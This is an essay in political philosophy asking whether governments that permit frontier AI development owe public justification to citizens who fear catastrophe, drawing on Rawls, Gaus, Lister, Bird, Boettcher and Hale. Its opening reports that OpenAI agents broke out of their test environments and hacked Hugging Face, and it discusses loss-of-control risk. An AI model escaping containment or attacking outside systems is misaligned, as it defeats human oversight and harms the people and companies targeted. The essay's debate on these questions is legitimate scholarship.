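# Do states that permit frontier AI development owe reasons to those who fear catastrophe?

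## The dispute and the idea of public reason

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council held a briefing, convened by France, on frontier AI, the most advanced AI models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly.

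The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right and that Britain would use its 2027 leadership of the G20 to seek a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted the international community to regulate AI as it had once regulated the atom. The United States refused, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to place it under new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sided with neither. He warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony", but he also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation, as The News International reported in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Calls for international agreement have continued. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,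 urged talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The dispute is over the catastrophe claim, the claim that frontier AI development carries a real chance of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A restricting state limits frontier development, or presses others to limit it, because of that claim. A permitting state lets development proceed on its territory without restrictions aimed at it. (A government can be both if it presses for limits abroad but leaves its own laboratories alone.) Suppose a nurse in Ohio has listened to Altman and Amodei on the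 dangers of AI and believes them. Her government has decided to let development continue, and she has to live with that decision and with what she believes is a chance of dying from it. Does her government owe her reasons? The theory of public reason is political philosophers' well-developed account of when governments owe people reasons, but in arguments about AI it is usually applied to states that want to restrict development. The question of whether it also applies to permitting states is much less familiar.

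### What public reason requires

The modern theory comes mainly from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he set out the liberal principle of legitimacy, which holds that citizens exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse. He later gave a simpler version, quoted by Shadd (2016) in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, in which power is proper only when those who use it sincerely believe that other citizens may reasonably accept the reasons they offer for using it.

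A government that decides its AI policy by lawful procedures, under a constitution everyone can endorse, satisfies the original principle even if it cannot give the nurse reasons for that policy. Under the later version, it must give reasons that bear on the decision itself. In general terms, which are closer to the later version, public reason is the requirement that political power be justified by reasons that all reasonable people subject to it could accept.

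The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this standard lies somewhere between consent and truth. A policy can meet it even if some people refuse to agree, but resting on something true is not enough. So the nurse cannot defeat a permissive AI policy just by withholding her consent, but her government does not meet the standard if it is right about the risk only on grounds she has no reason to accept.

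Rawls also limited who has to meet the standard and on which subjects. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) he applied it to government officials and candidates for office. Kratsios and Miliband therefore fall under it when they speak for their governments, while Altman and Amodei, as heads of private companies, do not. The subjects he had in mind were constitutional essentials, such as basic rights, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income, but not ordinary legislation. Critics have doubted that anyone can draw this line, since almost everything a government does or declines to do affects somebody's rights or resources. The line is especially hard to draw for AI policy, which puts everyone's most basic rights at stake if the catastrophe claim is true but looks much more like ordinary industrial policy if it is false. A government that relied on Rawls's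 limit to avoid explaining itself would have to assume that the claim is false, which is the question in dispute.

### Who counts as reasonable

"Reasonable" is a technical term here, and Shadd gives the two usual conditions. A reasonable person is prepared to cooperate with others on fair terms, and accepts that people who think freely and well will go on disagreeing about morality, religion and how to live. A person can meet both conditions without being correct or even sensible. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone can meet them, and so can someone who thinks the idea is science fiction. Someone who would sabotage data centres whatever fair terms others offered fails the first condition. Shadd himself thinks the conditions let in too many people. He argues that they can be satisfied by an anarchist like Mikhail Bakunin, who would reject every coercive law. Whatever one makes of that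 argument, conditions this loose will not exclude the nurse.

Rawls and his successors were chiefly concerned with disagreements about values, though, and the catastrophe claim is largely factual. Two further rules deal with facts. Under the first, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a factual claim gives nobody a reason once the evidence has falsified it. Under the second, idealisation, theorists ask what a person would accept if she had better information and reasoned more clearly. How much better is disputed, and the answer matters a great deal for AI. If the theorist gives the nurse every relevant fact, she knows how dangerous frontier development is, the factual disagreement disappears, and public reason becomes a test of truth after all. For the theory to be useful here, idealisation has to stop at roughly the evidence people can get at present,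 which does not settle the matter for either side.

Fear alone is not enough either. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued at the Council that science-fiction imagery could increase public fear and that such narratives should not drive decisions. A defender of public reason can agree with much of this. But a government has to answer the case behind the nurse's fear, and she has a case because an AI system did escape its test environment and attack a company.

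### Shared reasons or separate ones

Theorists disagree about whether everyone must accept the same reasons for a law. The disagreement is easiest to see in a formula from the encyclopedia's entry on public justification. On this formula, a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if each person *i* who lives under it has a sufficient reason, *R<sub>i</sub>*, to support it. A reason is sufficient if it counts in favour of the law for that person and nothing she knows or values defeats it.

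On consensus accounts, which most theorists prefer, the reason must be one that everyone can share, so *R<sub>i</sub>* is the same for each person. On convergence accounts, which Gerald Gaus did most to develop, the reasons may differ as long as each person has one. In the standard illustration, someone who has apples and wants bananas trades with someone who has bananas and wants apples. Each has a good reason to trade, but their reasons differ, and neither needs to know the other's.

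Convergence theorists limit which reasons they admit. Their loosest test is intelligibility. Other people must be able to see that the reason is a good one for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards. Accessibility is stricter and requires that the reason be a good one by standards everybody holds in common. Shareability is stricter still and requires that it be a reason for everybody. A man who opposes frontier AI because he finds a warning against it in scripture may have a reason that is intelligible to his neighbours, but it is not accessible. An engineer who cites the attack on Hugging Face has an accessible reason, since anyone can weigh the incident by ordinary standards of evidence, even if they end up less worried than she is. The wish not to die in a catastrophe is among the most shareable reasons.

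Although the consensus account admits fewer kinds of reasons, it is in one respect easier for a permitting state to satisfy. Rawls and several of his followers require only that the government argue from general, non-sectarian reasons, and Shadd notes that citizens may still reasonably disagree about which policy those reasons support. A government that cites medical progress and national security has offered the nurse reasons of the right type, even if she thinks they weigh little against extinction. The convergence account gives her more power because it requires that she have sufficient reason to endorse the policy, given her own beliefs about the risk. She may have such a reason if her child is sick and she expects AI to find the cure. If she has none, the policy lacks public justification, however many other people have reasons to support it.

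### Three things called the burden of proof

People who argue about AI policy often ask which side has the burden of proof. The phrase conflates three things. The duty to explain is the duty to give affected people reasons. The burden of evidence is the duty to produce evidence for or against the risk. The default is the outcome that stands when neither side's case succeeds. The duty to explain applies regardless of which side bears the burden of evidence or benefits from the default.

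The duty to explain a decision, the burden of evidence and the default when the evidence is inconclusive can be assigned separately, as a dispute in a block of flats shows. A man on the second floor has a wood-burning stove. The woman above him thinks it will set the building on fire and asks the residents' committee to ban it. The committee lets him keep it and, because it made the decision, should tell her why. The burden of evidence falls on the man. Because he can let an inspector into his flat, the house rules require him to get the stove inspected and hand over the report. Suppose two competent inspectors read that report in opposite ways. The default then goes against the woman, because under the house rules a stove already in use stays until someone shows it to be dangerous. The residents could reverse that default, so that no stove may be used until someone shows it to be safe, and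 the committee would still owe her an explanation.

Much of what speakers asked for at the Security Council concerned evidence and defaults. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). This would put the burden of evidence on companies and prohibit development by default. Altman similarly proposed that companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Evidence can also come from bodies other than companies. Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) that Guterres described the scientific panel as a body that gives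 all countries the same evidence to work from.

None of these proposals settles what a government must tell the nurse. Bengio came close to the subject when he said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", but a person can have a share in making a decision without getting an explanation of it, or the reverse.

Public reason does not by itself establish a duty to explain. A policy can have a public justification that nobody has ever stated, because it is enough that people have sufficient reasons to accept the policy. A permitting state might therefore be fully justified towards the nurse without telling her anything, but she could not tell it apart from a state that had no justification. A defender of the duty to explain needs a further premise, such as that respect for her includes letting her check whether a justification exists. Rawls's later version supplies something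 close to this premise, since it refers to the reasons that officials offer.

The default when public justification fails depends on what the theorist thinks needs justifying. If coercion needs justifying, a coercive law that fails the test is rejected, and people stay free to do what it would have forbidden. Andrew Lister thinks the reasons for a decision need justifying. On his view, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Public Reason and Political Community* summarises it, failure only excludes the reasons that people do not share, and the state may still coerce if the balance of shared reasons supports it. For frontier AI, the first default favours the laboratories, but Lister's does not favour any side in advance.

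### Three ways to reject the catastrophe claim

"Rejecting the catastrophe claim" is also ambiguous. A state can deny that frontier development carries any real chance of catastrophe. It can accept the risk but deny that it warrants restriction, for example because the benefits are too large or because restriction would not work. Or it can deny that outsiders have any say and decline to discuss the risk with them.

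None of the governments quoted in the news reports of the September meeting denied the risk outright. Kratsios came closest to granting the risk but denying that it warrants restriction when he said that worries about control are no reason to pause, though he could have said this even if he thought the worries were baseless. A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That comes much closer to denying outsiders a say. Even so, a state can refuse to let foreigners govern it and still think it should explain itself to them. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often get no chance to give their view of rules that affect them, and a government could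 address that complaint without giving anyone a veto.

The duty to explain, if there is one, may differ with each kind of rejection. A state that denies the risk would have to show people like the nurse why the evidence that alarms them should not. A state that grants the risk would instead have to explain how large a chance of catastrophe it accepts, in exchange for what, and why the people exposed to it should put up with it. A state that denies outsiders a say would have to explain why the border makes the difference, though that explanation would not apply to the nurse, who lives in Ohio. Anyone judging a state's reasons needs to know which rejection they are meant to support, because an argument about sovereignty does not answer a question about evidence.

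All of this assumes that permitting calls for public justification. According to the asymmetry thesis, which usually rests on a presumption in favour of liberty, only those who restrict owe public justification, because only they coerce. According to the symmetry thesis, permitting and restricting both need public justification, because both determine what others must live with.

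## Whether only coercion needs public justification

A woman who wants to paint her front door purple doesn't owe her neighbor an explanation, but he owes her a reason if he stops her. The asymmetry thesis applies this everyday thought to the state, and the argument for it goes roughly as follows.

1. People may act on their own judgment unless someone has a justification for interfering. This is the presumption of liberty, which Gerald Gaus defended with an example he took from the philosopher Stanley Benn.
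2. Coercion overrides a person's judgment. Someone who faces a fine or prison for doing what she thinks right has to act on the coercer's view of the matter instead of her own.
3. Reasonable people disagree, so the person facing coercion may have thought about the question just as well as those who coerce her. To treat her as an equal, they must have reasons that she could accept.
4. A government that leaves people free overrides nobody's judgment. AI laboratories act on theirs. The nurse in Ohio keeps hers, and she can campaign against the laboratories, boycott their products and vote.
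5. So a restricting state owes public justification and a permitting state owes none.

This argument is obviously useful to a permitting state, because it does not depend on showing that the nurse is wrong about the risk. Her government could grant that she may be right and still decline to explain itself. But the first three claims establish only that coercion needs public justification. The conclusion that nothing else does follows only if the fourth claim includes an unstated assumption that overriding someone's judgment is the only thing a government can do that calls for reasons.

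### The argument in AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, apply the argument to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody a reason, since people can ignore the odds, but a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, because the use of power is legitimate only if it is justified. They regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that states should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think every existing estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is such a belief, because no forecaster has a sound method for estimating it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates. Their example is a restriction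 on open models, which anyone can download and run. It would make people and companies that stand to gain from those models give them up because of a speculative risk.

The premise about policymakers applies to more decisions than the conclusion does. A minister who lets development go on because a forecaster put the risk near zero is also acting on a forecast, and the low estimates are guesses if the high ones are. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the ground that the people who want governments to restrict freedom rely on high estimates. They conclude that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, and add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone proposed restrictions because of them. This is consistent, but only the presumption of liberty gives a reason to examine just the errors that favour restriction.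 The footnote also concerns only who must produce evidence, so someone who accepts it can still think that a government owes the nurse an explanation for trusting the low estimates.

A reader who commented beneath the essay asked whether uncertainty was a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they could know that if nobody could estimate the risk. They had also recommended policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

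They restated the principle a year later in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which they argue that people can go on controlling AI much as they have controlled other technologies. They word the principle a little more carefully there, writing that only "certain kinds of restrictions" violate it. Requiring a licence to develop some AI models restricts freedom, while publicly funding defences against AI risks does not. They think the opposition to California's AI safety bill shows that this difference matters to people. Some opponents were companies with money at stake, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many in this second group thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its justifications could not convince anyone who did not already share the bill's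 unstated premises. That is probably an accurate account of how these opponents felt. But the nurse may feel the same way about a government that takes for granted that AI is safe enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor's observation does not explain why her complaint should count for less.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies, whether permissive or restrictive, to be robust, meaning that they help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. By their own account, some permissive policies do badly on this test. They write that promoting open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue such policies anyway, cautiously, and get better at changing course. The nurse could ask why her government should bet on one side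 of a question that Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to keep disputing. They answer that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands creates dangers of its own. But if the asymmetry thesis is true, a permitting state need not give her this kind of answer.

By May 2026 the principle had become more like a sliding scale. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They list three features that make an intervention extraordinary. Such an intervention restricts an activity because of harm people anticipate but have not yet seen. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government stops a company from releasing a model that criminals might misuse. And it bypasses normal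 lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

They add that precaution is sometimes warranted, and even call American export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, while granting that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. That judgment seems hard to reconcile with a flat rule against limiting freedom on grounds that reasonable people reject, but it fits easily with a bar for justification that rises as the intervention becomes more severe. Their historical cases fit too. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption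 software, and later had to retreat. These are good reasons to set a high bar for restrictions, but they leave open whether a decision not to restrict also needs justification.

### Pebbles on a beach

All of this depends on the presumption of liberty, whose usual support is Benn's example of a man who sits on a public beach splitting pebbles by knocking them together. A passer-by may ask him what he is doing, but he does not have to justify it to her. If she handcuffs him or takes the pebbles away, he can demand a justification, and she cannot reply that he never gave her one for splitting pebbles.

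Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, accept the verdict about the beach but not the lesson that Gaus and his followers draw from it. They argue that the example shows, at best, the trivial point that if a case is described so that only one moral concern is relevant, there will be a presumption in favour of that concern. On a beach where the only thing at issue is whether someone kicks a dog, only a person who wants to kick it needs a justification. This yields a presumption against kicking dogs, but nobody would infer that cruelty is the only thing people ever have to justify. Likewise, interference is the only thing that needs defending on Benn's beach because nothing is at stake except the man's freedom. Gaus and Shaun Nichols also tried to show experimentally that people's intuitions about such cases are fairly uniform. Brennan and Freiman deny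 that the results show this. Even if they did, uniform intuitions about pebbles would reveal little about cases in which more than one person has something to lose.

Frontier AI is much more like a beach where the pebbles throw off splinters than like Benn's. Some people who know about stone think a splinter could blind the passer-by, and others think this is nonsense. The lifeguard in charge of the beach has heard both sides and let the man carry on. If the passer-by asks why, it would be strange for the lifeguard to say that only people who stop others from splitting pebbles have to give reasons. The passer-by deserves an answer, even if the lifeguard was right to let the man continue and she still has no right to handcuff him.

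No defender of the presumption appears to have published a reply to Brennan and Freiman. One possible reply is that the presumption never depended on the pebbles. In an earlier exchange, *On two critics of justificatory liberalism*, Gaus (2010) based his theory on the principle that people must justify any authority they claim over others, as well as any coercion they use against them. This principle presumably rests on the idea that nobody is born with authority over anyone else, which is more plausible than anything drawn from a single example. Gaus also thought that the principle led to limited government without committing him to libertarianism. But it gives the asymmetry thesis little support, because it covers claims of authority as well as coercion. A government that decides for everybody that frontier AI development may continue, and expects them to abide by the decision, is arguably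 claiming authority over the nurse even though it does not order her to do anything about AI.

At least one defence of asymmetry starts instead from civic equality, the idea that citizens are and should be equals before the state. Kugelberg (2021), in *Democratising Public Reason*, derives public reason from this idea, but still concludes that the duty to offer public reasons should fall unequally on the two sides in debates over invasive laws, such as bans on the burqa. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. A licence requirement for companies that train the largest models intrudes much less on anyone's life than a rule about what a woman may wear. Kugelberg's duties also fall on citizens who campaign for or against a law, whereas the nurse is asking about her government.

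Brennan and Freiman themselves think that public reason liberalism is in serious jeopardy without the presumption of liberty. If they are right, the asymmetry thesis would be false, but this would help the nurse very little, because neither the restricting state nor the permitting state would owe anyone a public justification. Her claim needs a theory on which something other than coercion requires public justification, and philosophers have offered several.

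### Power over basic matters

Rawls's theory is the most familiar of these. Boettcher (2017), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, states a version for decisions about the basic structure, meaning a society's main constitutional, political and economic institutions. Such a decision is publicly justified if and only if every reasonable member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it over the alternatives. The reasons must also be accessible, credible, reasonably acceptable and sincerely held.

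This formula covers decisions whatever their content, so it applies to a vote in Congress against a licensing law just as it does to a vote for one. It is also comparative, so the government needs reasons for preferring unlicensed development to licensed development, and showing that unlicensed development is tolerable is not enough. The formula does not make inaction the default until everyone agrees.

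Boettcher singles out the basic structure because three features occur together. People do not choose to belong to a political society. The society runs on law, which is coercive as a system even when a particular rule threatens nobody. And people have no higher body to take their complaints to. The nurse cannot resign from the United States the way she could resign from a club whose policies frighten her, and no other authority can overrule her government if it gets AI wrong.

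Rawls limited public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a government might say that leaving an industry alone is not a decision about either. A permitting state will find this hard to maintain if it justifies its policy by the enormous benefits of AI, because a technology that is going to transform work, medicine and national defence will also change the economic institutions Rawls had in mind, whether or not it threatens anyone's survival. Some of Rawls's successors have dropped the limit anyway. Jonathan Quong thinks public reason should apply, whenever possible, to all decisions in which citizens exercise political power over one another. On that broader view, how AI policy is classified hardly matters, and the question is whether a government that permits development is exercising power over the people who fear it.

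The Rawlsian view has a gap because it applies only to decisions, and some governments have never made one about AI. A country where nobody has ever raised the subject may have exactly the same laws as a country whose parliament debated an AI bill and rejected it, but only the second has made a decision that its citizens can examine.

### The reasons behind a decision

Public justification can be a test of coercive laws or, as Lister prefers, of the reasons behind political decisions. He drew this distinction in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (2011) because of a problem about taxation. If every coercive law has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, one reasonable libertarian can block redistribution. The problem is much less pressing if the test applies to reasons. People who agree that fairness and prosperity are both relevant can disagree about the right rate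 of tax, and the government may still set one. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lister also argues that the state may legalise same-sex marriage if the test applies to reasons, but probably has to abolish legal marriage altogether if it applies to coercion.

For AI, a test of coercive laws leads to something close to the asymmetry thesis. A licensing law has to pass the test, and one reasonable developer's objection may be enough to defeat it, but a decision to have no law does not have to pass it. A test of reasons applies to both decisions in the same way. Suppose a legislature rejects a licensing bill by a few votes. Some members vote against it because they expect AI to speed up medical research, some because they believe God would not let machines destroy humanity, and some because an AI company is paying for their campaigns. Everyone can weigh the first reason, but the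 second depends on a faith that many citizens do not share, and the third is a reason only for the members who receive the money. On Lister's model, the legislature must set aside the last two reasons and ask whether the remaining reasons support the vote.

They may well support it, in which case the nurse has no further complaint under this model, even if she thinks faster medical research is worth much less than a lower chance of extinction. This is a limitation of the model. Kevin Vallier, who reviewed Lister's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to the parallel result for coercive laws, that the state may coerce a citizen who thinks the shared reasons count decisively against the law. Lister defends this result by appealing to civic friendship, a valuable relationship that he thinks citizens have when they make decisions together for reasons they can all recognise. Vallier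 doubts that people become better friends by forcing one another to obey laws based on a disputed balance of reasons, or by asking religious citizens to keep their deepest convictions out of politics.

Vallier may be right about how friends should treat people they are about to coerce, but his objection does not show that friends may ignore one another's questions about everything else. If civic friendship is valuable, a citizen who asks why her government has accepted what she believes is a risk of her death seems to be owed an answer, whether or not the decision coerced anyone.

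### Bird's lottery

Lister leaves room for a theory in which public justification is about coercion. Colin Bird, whose 2014 article Boettcher discusses, thinks coercion does not explain the requirement at all. He imagines a state that runs a lottery nobody has to enter and spends the proceeds promoting one contested ideal of how to live, through voluntary classes, research grants and public monuments. Bird thinks citizens who reasonably reject the ideal have a grievance even though nobody is forced to do anything, because the government is acting in their name on grounds they cannot condone. He concludes that public justification protects people's standing as equal co-authors of what their democracy does.

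Other philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by looking at coercion that seems not to need public justification. Van Schoelandt (2015), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, takes up the old objection that a state cannot protect basic rights against deeply illiberal people if it may use force only for reasons that all citizens can accept. He distinguishes the interpersonal justification found in theories of public reason from impersonal kinds. For example, police officers who stop a man on his way to blow up a data centre need to be acting rightly, but they hardly need reasons that he would accept. If both this case and the lottery are sound, coercion is neither necessary nor sufficient to create a demand for public justification.

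A decision to let frontier AI development continue is fairly similar to the lottery. The government makes it in the nurse's name, as one of the citizens who share responsibility for national policy, and can do so without coercing her. But Bird's theory doesn't address her main complaint, which is that the government has misjudged the danger. Bird distinguishes correctness-based complaints, that a policy is mistaken, from standpoint-dissonance complaints, that it rests on an outlook the citizen cannot reconcile with her own reasonable commitments. On his theory, public justification answers only the second kind. The nurse would have that kind of complaint if, say, officials had permitted development because they welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity as the next stage of evolution. If they rely on ordinary values and ordinary evidence, they can satisfy Bird's requirement while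 being badly wrong about the risk.

Boettcher thinks Bird goes too far. He imagines a neighbourhood association that holds a weekly games evening, open to anyone, and spends the profits on youth programmes that discourage rigid gender roles. The programmes rest on a progressive religious creed that most of the residents share. Some residents dislike the programmes and resent their neighbourhood's reputation for running them. These residents cannot condone what the association does in their name, but it would be odd to say that the association had violated a requirement of public justification. Boettcher infers that condoning cannot be the whole explanation. He thinks citizens' shared responsibility matters in politics because political society is involuntary, coercive and final, and a neighbourhood association is none of these. Bird could appeal to involuntariness alone, but Boettcher replies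 that nobody chooses their family either, and few people think filial duties need public justification.

On Boettcher's view, then, coercion is part of the reason political decisions need public justification, although many of those decisions are not themselves coercive. This seems the most plausible position, and it does not support the asymmetry thesis, because the body that decides to leave the laboratories alone is the same involuntary, coercive and final authority that would otherwise have licensed them. The view also explains why the laboratories are in a different position. OpenAI is a private company, and its decision to train a model is more like the games evening than the lottery. Whatever OpenAI owes the nurse for exposing her to danger, it does not owe her public justification in this sense.

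### The higher bar for coercion

Even if we reject the asymmetry thesis, a state that bans large training runs has more to justify than one that permits them. Bird himself holds that political action is legitimate only to the extent that any coercion it requires is properly justified, and he treats this as a separate demand from public justification. A state that bans the runs must answer the developer who says that the ban will not work or is harsher than necessary, and it must also have reasons that citizens generally can condone. A state that permits the runs owes citizens such reasons too, but it has coerced no developer. Robert Audi, whom Boettcher also cites, thinks the demands of public justification rise as coercion becomes more immediate or more restrictive. Kapoor and Narayanan had reached a similar position by 2026.

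If the justification a law needs increases with how coercive it is, then a ban on training any model above a certain size, enforced with prison sentences, needs a very strong case, while a rule that companies must report serious incidents needs a much weaker one. *AI as Normal Technology* lists reporting requirements and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI develops. A government can therefore reasonably defend its refusal to ban frontier development by pointing to how coercive a ban would be, but the same defense is much weaker if it also refuses to require incident reports.

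The burdens a policy imposes, as well as its coerciveness, can increase the need to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that explanation matters especially when a policy is burdensome, and still more when the burdens fall unevenly. They had in mind what developers and users would lose through restrictions. If a chance of dying in a catastrophe is a burden on the nurse, the same consideration applies to a government that permits development. A light restriction on a few companies might then need less justification than the decision not to impose it.

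A ban would be coercive, which is a good reason not to adopt one, and a government can give that reason to a citizen who fears catastrophe. To do so properly, it would have to tell her which restrictions it had considered and why even the mild ones would burden the laboratories too much. A government that relied on the asymmetry thesis would instead cite the ban's coerciveness as grounds for not answering her at all.

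## Whether permitting AI development is something a state does

A state that permits AI development can agree that coercion is not the only thing that needs public justification and still say that it has done nothing that needs justifying. It can argue that OpenAI and Anthropic build the models with their own engineers and their investors' money, and that the government only refrains from stopping them. On this view, the nurse in Ohio should put her question to the laboratories rather than to her government.

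Whether this is a fair description depends on what it means to leave a laboratory free.

### What the law gives a laboratory

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. A person has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if he has no duty not to do it. He has a claim if somebody else owes him a duty. A liberty need not bring a claim with it, though people often assume it does. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but he has no complaint if one of the owners holds on to the dish. Hohfeld thought that whether the law should also protect a liberty from interference was a separate question of justice and policy.

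A laboratory with a bare liberty to train AI models would be in this man's position. The law would not forbid the training, but it would not stop a stranger from walking into the data centre and unplugging the machines, or an employee from taking a copy of the finished model home. Nobody would invest billions of dollars on those terms. Real laboratories have claims against other people as well as a liberty. Property law obliges everyone else to keep out, contract law binds suppliers and staff, and under American federal law a person who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years. The state stays out of the way only in the sense that it does not forbid the training, and it enforces the laboratory's claims with police if necessary.

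Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, thought that this enforcement was itself coercion. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he answered the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government protecting property merely prevents people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law forbids people to touch what they don't own, even peacefully, so the government is "forcing the non-owner to desist". Owners can lift this duty for a price, which gives them power over everyone else. Someone pays five cents for legal permission to eat a bag of peanuts, and someone with no property works for wages because the law bars him from the food and land that others own. Hale did not think this made property wrong. He thought people tend to call pressure "coercion" only when they already disapprove of it, and then give the coercion as their reason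 for disapproving.

If the nurse sits in the road outside a data centre that a laboratory is building and the police carry her away, the government has made her act on somebody else's view of the risk instead of her own. That is the asymmetry thesis's objection to coercion, so a permitting state does override some people's judgment. The government is also not well placed to tell her to look into the risk herself, because it enforces laws that keep from her some of the evidence she would need to find out whether her fears are justified. If a laboratory's internal tests find something alarming, an engineer who publishes the results may be breaking both a contract and a federal law. A 2016 statute protects employees who disclose a secret to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous without violating any law.

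Still, Hale's argument proves less than it seems to. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, objects that it applies to bodies as well as to property. The state protects a woman's right to keep both her kidneys, so by Hale's reasoning she coerces the dying patient who needs one. If coercion is everywhere, we cannot use it to identify which arrangements need a special defence. Zwolinski would keep Hale's broad use of the word but ask how much each instance matters, given the importance of what people are prevented from doing, the alternatives they have left and how directly someone compels them. By these measures, keeping the nurse off a building site matters little. The same law protects a bakery, and she has good reasons to want that law. Keeping test results secret matters much more, since they may bear on her survival.

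Hale's argument also fits AI less well than it fits the redistribution of wealth, where philosophers have mostly used it. *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* adapts an argument by the philosopher G. A. Cohen to a man with two houses and a man with none. If the state gives one house to the homeless man, it threatens to punish the owner for keeping that house and the homeless man for taking the other. If the state leaves things as they are, it threatens to punish the homeless man for taking either house. There are two threats in both cases, so redistribution does not add any. But a licensing law for AI does add one. Without the law, the state threatens the nurse if she interferes with the data centre. With the law, it still threatens her, and it also threatens any company that trains a large model without a licence. Defenders of the asymmetry thesis are therefore right that licensing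 means more coercion, but they are wrong if they think there was none before.

Gaus had an argument against even this much. He thought that people would agree on rights of private property before they considered particular policies, because such rights give each person an area in which her own judgment has authority. Protecting these rights would then be the starting point, and only departures from it would count as coercion. The reply in the same paper is that this argument does not settle how much property people have a right to, and still less what they may do on it. People can agree that everyone needs a home and a workshop free from interference without agreeing that someone may use a workshop to build a machine that could kill the neighbours. The nurse and her government disagree about whether frontier AI is such a machine.

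### Whether inaction can coerce

Boettcher's objection to the asymmetry thesis is about what states fail to do. He first made it in *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2015), which criticises the convergence model that Gaus and Vallier favour, where one citizen's objection can defeat a coercive law but not the absence of one. Boettcher contrasts this with the Marxist idea of structural coercion, in which people without property have to sell their labour on whatever terms they can get, even if no employer threatens them. A state that declines to regulate employment, restrict inheritance or guarantee health care leaves this pressure in place. Boettcher later explained that his argument does not require the Marxists to be right. The model lets citizens object for any reason that is intelligible from their own standpoint, and the Marxist reason meets that standard.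 Some citizens can then reject inaction as coercive while others reject the remedies as coercive, so no system of property rights gets everyone's endorsement.

Vallier replied in 2016 that the model survives this, though he did not dismiss structural coercion as a confusion. He defended the asymmetry by appealing to a presumption against coercion, and complained that Boettcher had not addressed Gaus's detailed case for that presumption. He also noted that Boettcher's own alternative seems to let the state coerce people when the balance of reasons is inconclusive. This is a serious worry for AI, where the balance could remain inconclusive for years. But a presumption against coercion does not determine which policies are coercive, and structural coercion puts that in doubt.

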